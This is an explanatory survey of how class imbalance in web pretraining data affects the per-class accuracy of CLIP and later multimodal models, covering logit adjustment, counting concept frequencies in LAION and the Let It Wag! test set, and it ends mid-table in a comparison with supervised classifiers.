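# Class imbalance in pretraining data and its effect on per-class accuracy

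## Label priors, long tails and two ways to fail on a rare class

A dataset has class imbalance when some classes have far more examples than others. A class is one of the categories a model has to choose among, such as the species in a set of wildlife photographs. Images and text from the web are imbalanced, with dogs appearing much more often than otters. Models trained on such data tend to be less accurate on the rarer classes.

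Developers pretrain large general-purpose models on very large datasets, mostly from the web, without a specific task in mind. They or others then fine-tune the models on a smaller labelled dataset for one task. An imbalance in the pretraining data can therefore affect a task even when the fine-tuning data are balanced. People working on that task often cannot check for such an imbalance, because developers seldom publish their pretraining data.

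### How CLIP classifies an image

Most of the evidence concerns CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and its successors. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained two networks on them together. One network turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs, raises the cosine similarity of the matching vectors, and lowers it for all the mismatched combinations in the batch. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

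Nothing in this procedure mentions a fixed set of classes. To get a classifier out of it, a user writes each class name into a short text such as "A photo of a {label}." and lets the text network turn the K texts into K vectors, w₁ to w_K. For a new image x with vector v, the model's raw score for class k is

z_k = a · cos(v, w_k),

where a is a scaling factor that the model learned in pretraining. A raw score of this kind is a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

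P(k | x) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The model predicts the class with the highest probability. A pretrained model used this way is called a zero-shot classifier because it is given only the class names and has no training on the task. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of objects and animals, Radford and colleagues' best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images.

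An ordinary classifier usually adds a learned constant to each class's logit, and those constants can easily encode a preference for frequent classes. The zero-shot classifier has no such constants, but it can still favour some classes. If the vector w_k lies close to the average direction of all image vectors, class k gets a fairly high score on almost every image, much as if a positive constant had been added to its logit.

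### What an average can hide

Per-class accuracy is the share of test examples of one class that the model labels correctly. Overall accuracy pools all the examples, so frequent classes affect it more than rare ones. The invented figures below show how much the two can differ.

| Class | Test images | Correct | Per-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 600 | 582 | 97% |
| Cat | 350 | 329 | 94% |
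| Otter | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| All images | 1,000 | 916 | 91.6% |

The model misclassifies nine in ten otters, yet its overall accuracy is 91.6%. The plain mean of the three per-class accuracies is 67%, low enough that a reader might suspect a problem. One minus this mean is the balanced error, a common measure in research on imbalanced data.

When there are many classes, overall accuracy can hide failures on a few of them, even if every class has the same number of test images. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, found ten ImageNet classes on which a CLIP model had 0% accuracy, while its overall accuracy was 64.1%. Ten classes out of 1,000 can change the mean by at most one percentage point, so Shao and colleagues also report the mean accuracy over the k worst classes. They chose the ten classes by accuracy and did not check how often each occurs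 in the pretraining data, so their result is not evidence that rarity caused the failures.

### Three label priors and the long tail

The label prior of a dataset, written P(y), is the share of its examples that belong to each class y. Three label priors matter for a fine-tuned model. Suppose a park service fine-tunes CLIP to sort photographs from riverside cameras into beavers and otters.

- The pretraining prior, q(y), is the label prior of the pretraining data over the classes of the later task: here, the relative shares of beavers and otters among CLIP's 400 million pairs.
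- The downstream training prior, s(y), is the label prior of the fine-tuning data. The park service can count it, and can make it even by picking as many photographs of one animal as of the other.
- The target prior, t(y), is the label prior of the data on which the model is finally used or tested, which depends on what swims past the cameras.

A class can be rare in one of the three and common in another. Otters, for example, could be scarce on the web but common in this river. The terms "head class" (one of the most frequent) and "tail class" (one of the least frequent) are therefore unclear unless the reader knows which ranking they refer to. In *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) call the skew a model inherits from pretraining "parameter imbalance" and the skew added by the fine-tuning data "data imbalance".

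A dataset has a long tail when a few classes hold most of the examples and most classes have few each. The usual measure of this skew is the imbalance factor, the largest class share divided by the smallest. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019) lists a factor of 1.78 for the ordinary ImageNet training set and 500 for the 2018 edition of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in 8,142 classes. The measure is crude because it depends only on the largest and smallest classes. One very rare class among a thousand equal ones can give the same factor as a smooth decline across all of them. Chen and colleagues also apply the measure to the pretraining prior, using an estimate of q in place of a count.

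*Generalized Logit Adjustment* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes by CLIP's estimated pretraining prior and split them into thirds. Zero-shot CLIP classified 78.0% of images correctly in the head third and 57.2% in the tail third. However, the paper estimated the prior from the model's own outputs on labelled images, so a class that the model seldom predicts will tend to have both a low estimated prior and a low accuracy, whatever its true frequency on the web. Some of the 20.8-point gap may therefore come from how the classes were grouped.

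### From Bayes' rule to logit adjustment

A good classifier should favor frequent classes when an image is unclear. If four in five animals are beavers, a blurred photograph of a wet, brown animal is more likely to show a beaver. This preference does harm when the class proportions differ from those the model learned.

How to remove the label prior depends on what else changes between the two settings. The standard assumption is label shift, which means that the class shares, P(y), differ between datasets while the distribution of examples within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) motivates this assumption with medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. During an epidemic, many more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms as before.

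Write P_q(y | x) for the probability of class y given image x in the pretraining data, and P_t(y | x) for the same probability in the target data. Such a probability, which takes the image into account, is a posterior. Bayes' rule gives one equation for each setting:

P_q(y | x) = P(x | y) · q(y) / P_q(x)

P_t(y | x) = P(x | y) · t(y) / P_t(x)

Under label shift the term P(x | y) is the same in both, so dividing the second equation by the first removes it. What remains is the ratio of the two priors, times P_q(x) / P_t(x). That last factor does not depend on the class and drops out once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Hence

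P_t(y | x) ∝ P_q(y | x) · t(y) / q(y).

The target posterior is proportional to the pretraining posterior times the target prior over the pretraining prior. On the scale of logits, where multiplication becomes addition, the correction to each class is

z_y − log q(y) + log t(y).

In a balanced target, all classes have equal shares, so log t(y) is the same for every class and can be dropped. The rule then subtracts the logarithm of each class's prior from its logit, which is called logit adjustment.

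Suppose, for example, that beavers make up 80% and otters 20% of the relevant pretraining images, so that q = (0.8, 0.2), and that the model gives a certain photograph the probabilities (0.7, 0.3). Without adjustment, the answer is "beaver". Dividing by the prior gives 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 for beaver and 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 for otter. Rescaled to add up to one, these are about (0.37, 0.63), so the answer becomes "otter". The photograph is evidence for an otter because it lowers the probability of a beaver from the prior of 0.8 to 0.7. The correct answer still depends on the target prior. "Otter" is more likely only where otters make up more than about 37% of the animals, so in a river with 30% otters the answer should remain "beaver".

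Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker already called the formula well known in 2002, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. Their example was a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people, so a classifier is trained on a disease rate that differs from the rate outside the study. The formula's use in long-tail learning with neural networks goes back to *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (2020), in which Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues describe the idea as a classic one. They showed that, given the true probabilities, the adjusted logits lead to the lowest possible balanced error, and they built the same offset into the training loss as an alternative to correcting a finished model. They also added a tuning factor τ, so that the amount to subtract becomes τ · log P(y). In theory τ should be 1, but the derivation requires calibrated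 outputs, meaning that answers given with 70% probability are right 70% of the time, and the outputs of neural networks are often not calibrated.

The label shift assumption can also fail. Zhu and colleagues imagine a pretraining dataset of photographs and sketches with equal numbers of dogs and cats overall, but more dogs than cats among the sketches. A correction based on the overall prior would change nothing because that prior is even, yet the model would still favour dogs when classifying sketches. The correction needs to remove the label prior among pretraining images that resemble the task's images, which can differ from the prior over the whole dataset.

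With CLIP there is a further difficulty, because the derivation takes the model's output to be the pretraining posterior. Training an ordinary classifier aims at exactly that. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, show that CLIP's training aims at something else: at its optimum, the exponential of the scaled similarity is proportional to

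P(text | image) / P(text).

The division removes the effect of how common the text is. Roughly, a common caption is more often the correct match for an image in a batch, but it is also proportionally more often an incorrect match for other images, and the two effects cancel. An ideal CLIP model would therefore need no logit adjustment for a balanced target. Real models evidently aren't ideal, since Zhu and colleagues improved zero-shot accuracy on all 11 datasets they tried by subtracting an estimate of log q. It seems safest to treat such an estimate as measuring the bias toward each class that remains in the model's outputs, which may not match the class's share of the captions.

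### Prediction bias and weak representation

Logit adjustment moves the point at which a model switches from one answer to another, but it doesn't teach the model what an otter looks like. Whether it can help therefore depends on why the model fails on the rare class, which can happen for two quite different reasons.

In the earlier example of beavers and otters, let d be the otter logit minus the beaver logit, so the model answers "otter" when d is above zero. Suppose d runs from −1.5 to −0.3 on 100 photographs of otters, and from −4 to −2 on 100 photographs of beavers. The model calls every animal a beaver, so its accuracy on otters is 0%, even though d separates the two species completely. Adding 1.75 to the otter logit makes all 200 answers correct. The model's error here is prediction bias, a tendency to choose some classes too often, which a per-class offset can correct.

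Now suppose that d runs from −3 to −1 for both animals, with the values spread in the same way. Accuracy on otters is again 0%, and the list of answers is the same as before. An offset of 2 now gets half the otters right and half the beavers wrong. A larger offset gets more otters right but equally many more beavers wrong, so the mean per-class accuracy stays at 50% whatever the offset. This is weak representation. The model's features, the numbers it uses to describe an image, are too poor to tell the class from others, and no per-class offset can fix that.

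One can tell the two failures apart by checking whether some set of per-class offsets recovers the accuracy. The test has to look at all the classes at once, because a large enough offset will bring any single class to 100% by making the model predict it for every image. One would choose the offsets that give the best mean per-class accuracy on some labelled images and then measure that accuracy on others, since with hundreds of classes and few images per class the search can easily fit noise. The test should also allow any offsets, because subtracting log q tries only one set and can fail on a model with good features if the estimate of q is poor.

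Real tail classes probably have both problems, since the same training causes both. *Neural Prior Estimation* (2026) describes how repeated updates from head-class examples shift the decision boundaries in favour of the head classes, while the tail classes get weaker and less stable supervision. An offset may therefore recover only part of the lost accuracy.

In a zero-shot classifier, the errors that remain after an offset is applied can come from the class name rather than the image features. ImageNet has one class for the crane that lifts loads and another for the bird, and Radford and colleagues note that the text network cannot distinguish the two when given only the word. An offset does not change the direction of a name's vector, so it cannot correct a vector that points the wrong way. A nearest-neighbour test avoids this problem because it doesn't use names and instead labels each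 image by the labelled images whose vectors are closest to it. Chen and colleagues applied this test to CLIP models fine-tuned on a long-tailed version of ImageNet. For the classes with the fewest downstream training images, nearest-neighbour accuracy was 66.14% after ordinary training and 66.43% after training with the logit-adjusted loss. The adjusted loss had hardly changed the features, and Chen and colleagues attribute most of its gain on these classes to the classifier on top of the features.

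## Counting classes in open pretraining data and comparing the counts with accuracy

Some pretraining datasets are public, so researchers can count how often a class occurs in them instead of inferring it from a model's outputs. Much of this work uses LAION-400M, which pairs about 400 million web images with their alt texts, the short descriptions that website authors attach to images. The images aren't labelled by class, so finding those that show otters, for example, means searching either the images themselves or the alt texts, which may use another name for the animal or not mention it at all. The number of pretraining samples that contain a class is its concept frequency. Dividing each class's concept frequency by the total over all the classes of a task gives a count-based version of the pretraining prior q.

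### Counting in the captions

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, counted classes from the captions alone, which take up far less storage than the full dataset (about 60 gigabytes rather than about 10 terabytes for LAION-400M). They asked ChatGPT for common names for each class and searched the captions for all of them, so a search for sneakers also finds captions that mention only "running shoes" or "athletic footwear". For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the search took five hours and returned 400 million captions from LAION-2B, a larger dataset with about two billion image-caption pairs.

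Many of the captions found this way are about something else. A search for "tiger" returns "tiger shark swimming in water" and captions about the golfer Tiger Woods. Parashar and colleagues therefore used Llama-2, an open language model, to check whether the word in each caption matched a definition of the class, and they counted only the captions that passed.

The choice of definition matters because a word like "samoyed", which is a dog breed in ImageNet, can also refer to a people of northwestern Siberia. To choose definitions, Parashar and colleagues downloaded 32 image-text pairs per class, checked them by hand, and adjusted the definitions until more than 85% of the accepted captions were correct. An error of up to 15% matters little when classes differ in frequency by factors of hundreds or thousands. Missed captions could matter more, and Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody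 can count them without true labels for the whole dataset.

### Checking the captions against the images

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) searched captions and images separately for each concept and kept the image-caption pairs that both searches found. Their 4,029 concepts come from 27 test datasets, 17 of them for classification. The concepts are the class names in the classification datasets and the nouns in the captions and prompts in the others, which test image retrieval or image generation.

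For the captions, Udandarao and colleagues used software that reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that "otters" becomes "otter", and built an index from each word to the captions containing it. For a name of several words, they looked up each word separately and kept the captions that contained them all. For the images, they used RAM++, a model that tags an image with concepts from a given list. RAM++ uses a short description of each concept, written by GPT-4, and outputs a probability that the concept is in the image. They set the threshold for accepting a tag at 0.7, the highest of three they tried, because they preferred missing some images to counting wrong ones. Tagging LAION-400M took about 2,070 hours on a single GPU machine.

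The table compares how the two methods should handle three difficult cases. The entries follow from the procedures and are not measured error rates.

| Case | Synonym search and language-model filter (Parashar and colleagues) | Caption index matched with image tags (Udandarao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| A caption about a tiger shark, in a count of tigers | The filter should reject it | The caption search accepts it, but the image tagger should reject it |
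| A caption that says "running shoes", in a count of sneakers | The synonym list finds it | The tagger can find the shoes, but the caption search misses them, so the pair drops out |
| A photo of a keyboard and a mouse with only "keyboard" in the caption, in a count of mice | The search misses it | The tagger can find the mouse, but the pair drops out |

Matching class names against captions misses a mouse that the caption doesn't mention. For CLIP, this omission may be reasonable, because such an image does little to help the model learn the word "mouse". Missing sneakers that are captioned "running shoes" is a more serious error, because CLIP still learns what sneakers look like from those images. The matched count is therefore likely to be too low for classes with several common names.

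Captions also leave out what their writers find obvious. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), people are less likely to write "yellow banana" than "green banana", although most bananas in photographs are presumably yellow. Counting the phrase would therefore make yellow bananas look rare. Vision-language models still handle such cases well because they can combine the frequent words "yellow" and "banana". A low count better predicts low accuracy when the name has no familiar parts to combine.

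The image tagger RAM++ also had to learn its concepts from data. If it recognises rare species poorly, it will miss them most often in the classes whose low frequency one wants to measure. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), which presents an open multimodal model, uses a newer way of sorting pretraining data that ignores captions and assigns each image to the concept names whose vectors are closest to the image's vector. This can find objects that the captions omit, but it also depends on an existing model's ability to recognise them.

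Udandarao and colleagues' counting method almost certainly missed some of the concepts it gave a count of zero. It found no red-necked grebes, for example, although this is a widespread water bird. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M classified 47.4% of images correctly for concepts with a count of zero and 46.4% for concepts with counts of 1 to 10. If the model had never seen the zero-count concepts, its accuracy on them should have been clearly lower. Udandarao and colleagues therefore excluded zero counts from their main analysis, and found much the same trend when they included them.

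### How uneven the counts are

In every dataset that Udandarao and colleagues examined, over two thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the dataset's size. The caption and image had no concept in common in 5.3% of pairs in LAION-400M, about 17% in two smaller datasets, CC-3M and CC-12M, and 36.5% in YFCC-15M, which comes from Flickr. When Udandarao and colleagues checked 200 random pairs per dataset by hand, they got similar figures, such as 7% for LAION-400M and 40.5% for YFCC-15M. A pair counts as aligned if it shares even one concept, so partial disagreement must be more common.

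The same concepts tend to be rare in all of the datasets. The correlation between the concept frequencies of two datasets ranged from 0.63, for CC-3M and LAION-400M, to 0.97, for CC-12M and YFCC-15M. The datasets differ greatly in size and filtering, but all come from the web. Counts from an open dataset can therefore serve as a rough substitute for those from a closed one. Parashar and colleagues compared LAION counts with the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data OpenAI never released. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet classes followed the LAION counts much as the accuracy of models trained on LAION did.

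Deliberate balancing removes only part of the skew. MetaCLIP, an attempt to reconstruct OpenAI's data collection, used about 500,000 search phrases and kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each. In the published statistics, Parashar and colleagues found an average of about 1,200 pairs per phrase, and fewer than 50 for over half of the phrases. A cap limits the pairs for common phrases but doesn't add any for rare ones. One kind of shoe can also reach the cap twice, because "sneaker" and "running shoes" are counted as separate phrases.

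Developers of more recent models have made opposite choices about how to sample rare concepts. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, the developers sampled images of rarer concepts more heavily, which produced a set of 85 million images. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a series of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes sampling prominent entities more heavily, to give the model a strong enough signal for them, and including obscure ones in smaller proportions. Counts from the raw web may therefore match the training data of some current models much better than that of others.

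### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

Udandarao and colleagues compared their counts with the performance of 34 models pretrained on five datasets. The evidence on per-class accuracy comes from the ten CLIP models. The other 24 generate images from text, and the comparison for them relies mostly on automatic ratings of how attractive the images are or how well they fit the prompt.

For each CLIP model, they took the concept frequencies from the dataset on which its developers had trained it. They then grouped the concepts into bins by the logarithm of their frequency and averaged the zero-shot accuracy within each bin. The averages rose roughly in a straight line. This relationship is called log-linear: accuracy rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the frequency grows by the same factor. As a formula,

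accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(n),

where n is the concept frequency and b is the slope, the gain in percentage points for every tenfold increase in n.

Suppose b is 6 and a model has 50% accuracy on a class with 100 pretraining samples. The line then predicts 56% for a class with 1,000 samples, 62% with 10,000 and 68% with 100,000. Going from 50% to 56% takes 900 more samples, while going from 62% to 68% takes 90,000 more. Doubling the samples adds 1.8 points from any starting point. Udandarao and colleagues describe this pattern as needing exponentially more data for a linear improvement. They also conclude that CLIP's "zero-shot" accuracy is due in large part to the presence of the tested concepts in its pretraining data. The line cannot continue forever, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

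A slope of 6 is realistic for LAION-400M. The table shows average accuracy by frequency for three of the ten models, with the training dataset first. ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 are designs for CLIP's image network, and ViT-L/14 is the largest.

| Counted samples per concept | CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M, ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 47.4% | 60.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 25.6% | 46.4% | 58.9% |
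| 10 to 100 | 32.1% | 50.5% | 62.4% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 45.7% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 57.1% | 65.0% | 76.7% |

From the bin for 1 to 10 samples to the bin for 1,000 to 10,000, accuracy rises by about 10.5 points per tenfold increase in samples for the CC-12M model, 6.2 for the smaller LAION-400M model and 5.9 for the larger one. The trend is only roughly linear on a log scale. For the smaller LAION-400M model, the gain grows from 4 points at the rare end to 9 at the frequent end. The larger model is about 12 points more accurate in every bin, so in this comparison the bigger network did little to reduce the effect of frequency.

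The trend held with three ways of writing the prompts, with counts from captions only or images only, and with two variants of CLIP's training method. In the plots for CC-3M and CC-12M, accuracy dipped at the highest frequencies. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that the dip comes from problems with the counts, because many of the most frequent names are ambiguous ("watch", "fly", "bear") or very broad ("dog", where ImageNet tests individual breeds).

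Averaging accuracy within a frequency bin removes the variation among concepts of similar frequency, so frequency correlates more strongly with the bin averages than with the accuracy of individual concepts. A class with 500 samples can be far above or below the trend line. Wen and colleagues report only a weak correlation between class frequency and CLIP's accuracy on individual classes.

Part of this variation may come from what else is in the picture. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) compared accuracy with the pointwise mutual information of pairs of concepts,

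PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

which is high when two concepts occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The division matters because rare pairs often consist of rare concepts. CLIP models trained on LAION-400M were more accurate on images of pairs with high PMI, and so were multimodal chat models that use CLIP to process images. A model may therefore recognise a common object less well in unusual company, which a count of single concepts cannot reveal.

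### Controlling for similar images and for the web

Frequent concepts might have higher accuracy because a larger class is more likely to include near-copies of the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues analysed a CLIP model trained on LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, without the 50 million images most similar to ImageNet's validation images. The model's accuracy was much lower, but still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency. This filter is probably less effective at removing near-copies of the other 16 classification datasets' test images.

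The same trend appeared when the analysis was repeated with SynthCI-30M, a dataset of 30 million artificial images and captions with a different distribution of concepts. The trend is therefore not limited to web photographs or to the concepts that are common on the web.

Neither control addresses the possibility that rare concepts are inherently harder to recognise. Removing near-copies still leaves warbler species that look alike, and an artificial dataset can contain easy and difficult classes, just as web data does.

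### Let It Wag!

To test rare concepts directly, Udandarao and colleagues built Let It Wag!, a test set of 290 of the least frequent concepts in their counts. Half of these concepts have fewer than 100 counted samples. The test set has about 130,000 images, spread evenly over the 290 classes. The team downloaded the images from Flickr and two search engines and checked them by hand. They accepted only images from after January 2023, to reduce overlap with pretraining data.

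All 40 CLIP models tested in the 2024 paper "No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" did worse on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet. The paper describes the drop as up to 20 percentage points, but its full results show gaps between 11.5 and 36.8 points. OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-B/16 network, for example, had 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet and 37.9% on Let It Wag! A much larger model trained on DataComp-DFN, a heavily filtered dataset, had the smallest gap, with 83.4% and 71.9%.

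Among the stronger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 additional points on Let It Wag!, so the gap between the two narrowed. More data and bigger networks together seem to have helped more than bigger networks alone. On LAION-400M, the gap shrank only from 27.4 points for ViT-B/32 to 26.2 for the larger ViT-L/14. On LAION-2B, it fell from 24.8 points for ViT-B/32 to 16.6 for a network with about 17 times as many parameters. Some narrowing would be expected anyway, because a model that already scores 80% on ImageNet has little room left to improve there.

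### Whether rare classes are simply harder

Many of the concepts in Let It Wag! are bird species, such as Cassin's finch and the prairie warbler, or aircraft types, such as the Airbus A310 and the MD-11. Telling these apart depends on small details and would be hard even with plenty of examples. ImageNet has such classes too, but also many that are easy to distinguish, such as household objects. Some of the accuracy gap between the two test sets must therefore come from difficulty rather than rarity. The log-linear trend has the same problem, since it pools 17 datasets that differ in both difficulty and rarity.

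Comparing classes within one dataset reduces the problem. Parashar and colleagues did this for nine datasets, using a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 network trained on LAION-400M. In each dataset, they defined the tail as the 20% of classes with the lowest counts and the head as the rest. The table gives the zero-shot accuracy for each group.

| Dataset | Head | Tail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 64.8% | 55.2% | 9.6 |
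| Bird species (CUB) | 69.1% | 40.1% | 29.0 |
| Flowers | 70.0% | 50.6% | 19.4 |
| Aircraft | 18.9% | 8.4% | 10.5 |
| Cars | 81.1% | 72.9% | 8.2 |
| Pets | 87.4% | 83.5% | 3.9 |
| Food | 80.4% | 82.5% | −2.1 |
| Textures (DTD) | 54.3% | 55.2% | −0.9 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 65.0% | 23.9% | 41.1 |
| Average | 65.7% | 52.5% | 13.2 |

The gap of 29 points among birds is hard to explain by difficulty alone, since all 200 classes are bird species, though the rarely photographed species may also be the drab ones that look alike. The satellite images show the widest gap, but that dataset has only ten classes, two of them in the tail. For textures, Parashar and colleagues blame overlapping class names such as "dotted" and "polka dotted". They offer no such explanation for food, where the tail did slightly better than the head.

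The table also shows that accuracy depends heavily on the subject. Accuracy is far lower for even the most frequent aircraft than for the rarest cars. Researchers who pool datasets can easily mistake such a difference for an effect of frequency, or miss a real effect because of it.

Shao and colleagues found that CLIP fails almost completely on a few ImageNet classes. Parashar and colleagues extended this finding to more than ten classes with accuracy below 10% and linked these failures to rarity. One of them is the night snake, which is among the rarest ImageNet classes in LAION. Such low accuracy could reflect either prediction bias or weak representation. Parashar and colleagues' method, REAL, replaces class names with more frequent synonyms. This raised accuracy on many tail classes without changing the model, so some failures on rare classes also come from the name.

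Errors in the test labels make classes look harder than they are. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) tested recent models on 31,250 ImageNet images, first with the original labels and then with corrected ones. The accuracy of InternVL3.5, an open multimodal model, rose from 64.1% to 72.4%. Wrong labels seem especially likely for species that people confuse, and if those species are also rare, labelling errors will exaggerate the effect of frequency on accuracy.

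Changing the class frequencies while keeping the test fixed gives stronger evidence. Parashar and colleagues' results allow a rough check of this kind because they cover the same classes for LAION-400M and for LAION-2B, which has about five times as many pairs. With LAION-2B, accuracy averaged over the nine datasets was 2.9 points higher in the head and 5.9 points higher in the tail. If every class became five times as frequent, a slope of 6.2 points per tenfold increase would predict a gain of 6.2 · log₁₀(5), or about 4.3 points, which is between the head and tail gains. The agreement is only suggestive because the two models may differ in more than their data.

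Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*. They grouped similar images in a pretraining dataset into up to 50,000 clusters and changed how often they sampled from each one. A cluster of c images gets a share of the training data proportional to c^α. With α = 1, the clusters keep their original proportions, and with α = 0, they all get equal shares. Liang and colleagues mostly used α = 0.2, which gives a cluster 1,000 times larger than another only about 4 times as much of the training data.

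In short training runs on DataComp, another open dataset, accuracy on Let It Wag! was 13.4% with the original proportions and 20.2% with α = 0.2. Setting α to 2, which exaggerated the skew, lowered it to 5.1%. In longer runs on LAION-400M, a model trained on a random half of the images had 31.9% accuracy on Let It Wag!, and one trained on the resampled data had 42.1%, although both processed the same number of images. Resampling also drew new images in each pass through the data. In a separate test on DataComp, this added only 0.7 points, and changing the cluster sizes added another 10.3.

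The 290 concepts and their test images were the same throughout, so differences in difficulty cannot explain these gains. Rarity in the pretraining data evidently lowers accuracy, but it is less clear how much of the original gap it explains. The resampling was applied to clusters rather than classes, so it changed the frequency of the 290 concepts only indirectly. Shrinking large clusters also removes redundant images, which probably helps with every class, since accuracy on ImageNet rose as well, from 59.8% to 65.0%. Some net gain would also be expected if the relationship between frequency and accuracy were log-linear. With a slope of 6 points per tenfold increase in frequency, halving the samples of a frequent class lowers its accuracy by 1.8 points, while making a rare class ten times as frequent raises its accuracy by 6.

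### Rare concepts in recent models

CLIP models have improved on Let It Wag! since 2024. Liang and colleagues' best model with a ViT-B/16 network reached 52.0%, compared with 37.9% for OpenAI's CLIP of the same design, and used about 3% of the computing time. It still scored about 21 points higher on ImageNet, at 72.6%. The best Let It Wag! result from 2024, 71.9% by the large DataComp-DFN model, is still higher than 52.0%, but that model has more than six times as many parameters.

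*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) found that early multimodal chat models such as GPT-4V and LLaVA, which accept images and answer in text, did much worse on ImageNet than CLIP, although many of them use CLIP to process images. The models contained the information needed to recognise the classes, but they needed enough training examples to turn it into the right name. Their accuracy on a class correlated strongly with how often the class had appeared in their training. Poor accuracy on a rare class therefore does not necessarily mean that a chat model's image features are poor.

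Current models can name many more things than earlier ones, but still do better on common things. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,500 questions in which a model must name something in a picture, such as a bird, a building or a product. A general answer like "dog" counts as wrong when the picture shows a Bichon Frise. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 47.4% correctly, Kimi K2.5 46.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 36.8% and GPT-5.2 28.0%. Newer versions may well score higher.

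These percentages would be misleading as estimates of everyday accuracy, because Zhou and colleagues first tried their questions on five leading models, discarded those that all five answered correctly, and removed some of the other easy ones. All five models had failed on 28% of the questions that remained. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, also made the benchmark, and this might have given Kimi some advantage. The scores aren't comparable with those on Let It Wag!, where a model chooses from a list of 290 names and doesn't have to produce one itself.

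The relation between difficulty and answer frequency is more informative. Questions that more of the five models had answered correctly tended to have more frequent answers. Zhou and colleagues took each answer's frequency rank from MetaCLIP's vocabulary, because the training data of most of the tested models are closed. Reviewers had checked the hardest questions for unclear pictures and wrong reference answers, so those flaws do not explain the relation. Similarity between species could still explain part of it, since the models did relatively poorly on plants and animals. Kimi K2.5, for instance, scored 64.8 on sports and 40.6 on nature, on a scale that combines accuracy with how often the model answers.

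The pattern also holds for categories that are not objects. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, compared how well models recognised 11 emotions in videos with how often the words for them occur in Google Books. The correlation was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL. Eleven emotions is a small sample, and those with rare names, such as "contempt" and "helplessness", probably also have subtler expressions than happiness, so the effect of rarity is again hard to separate from that of difficulty.

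Systems that look up information are still less accurate on obscure subjects. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about pictures using Wikipedia. The paper's own system was 74.3% accurate on subjects whose Wikipedia pages get more than 10,000 views a month and 41.2% accurate on those with fewer than 100. A rival system had a similar drop, from 71.1% to 40.3%. Page views measure popularity rather than frequency in the pretraining data, and the paper attributes the drop mainly to gaps in the collection that the systems search. The subject was missing from that collection in 26% of the failures that the paper's annotators examined.

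Subjects from recent news have a concept frequency near zero. *Worldwide LiveVQA* collected pictures and questions from news sites, YouTube and academic platforms between August and December 2025 and tested 15 multimodal models on them. Without a search tool, the models scored barely above chance. Further training on the new material improved their recall, but they still often failed when the question was reworded or the picture was rotated.

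## Why caption-trained models follow frequency less closely than ordinary classifiers

CLIP is more accurate on frequent concepts than on rare ones, but frequency affects accuracy even more in an ordinary classifier trained on similarly skewed data. Wen, Zhao and colleagues measured this difference and ran roughly 400 training experiments to find its causes (*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, 2024).

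### Two correlations with class frequency

Wen and colleagues compared CLIP with supervised classifiers, which learn from class labels instead of captions. Both used a ResNet-50 as the image network and compared image vectors with class vectors. Neither had a learned constant for each class, so any preference for frequent classes must lie in the vectors.

For each model, they ranked the ImageNet classes by counted frequency in the training data. Using Spearman's rank correlation, they compared this ranking with per-class accuracy and with the number of test images the model assigned to each class, rightly or wrongly. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. ImageNet has the same number of test images for every class, so a strong correlation between frequency and the number of predictions is a sign of prediction bias. A correlation between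 frequency and accuracy can come from either prediction bias or weak representation.

| Training data | Accuracy, supervised | Accuracy, CLIP | Predictions, supervised | Predictions, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| LAIONet | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| YFCC-15M | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

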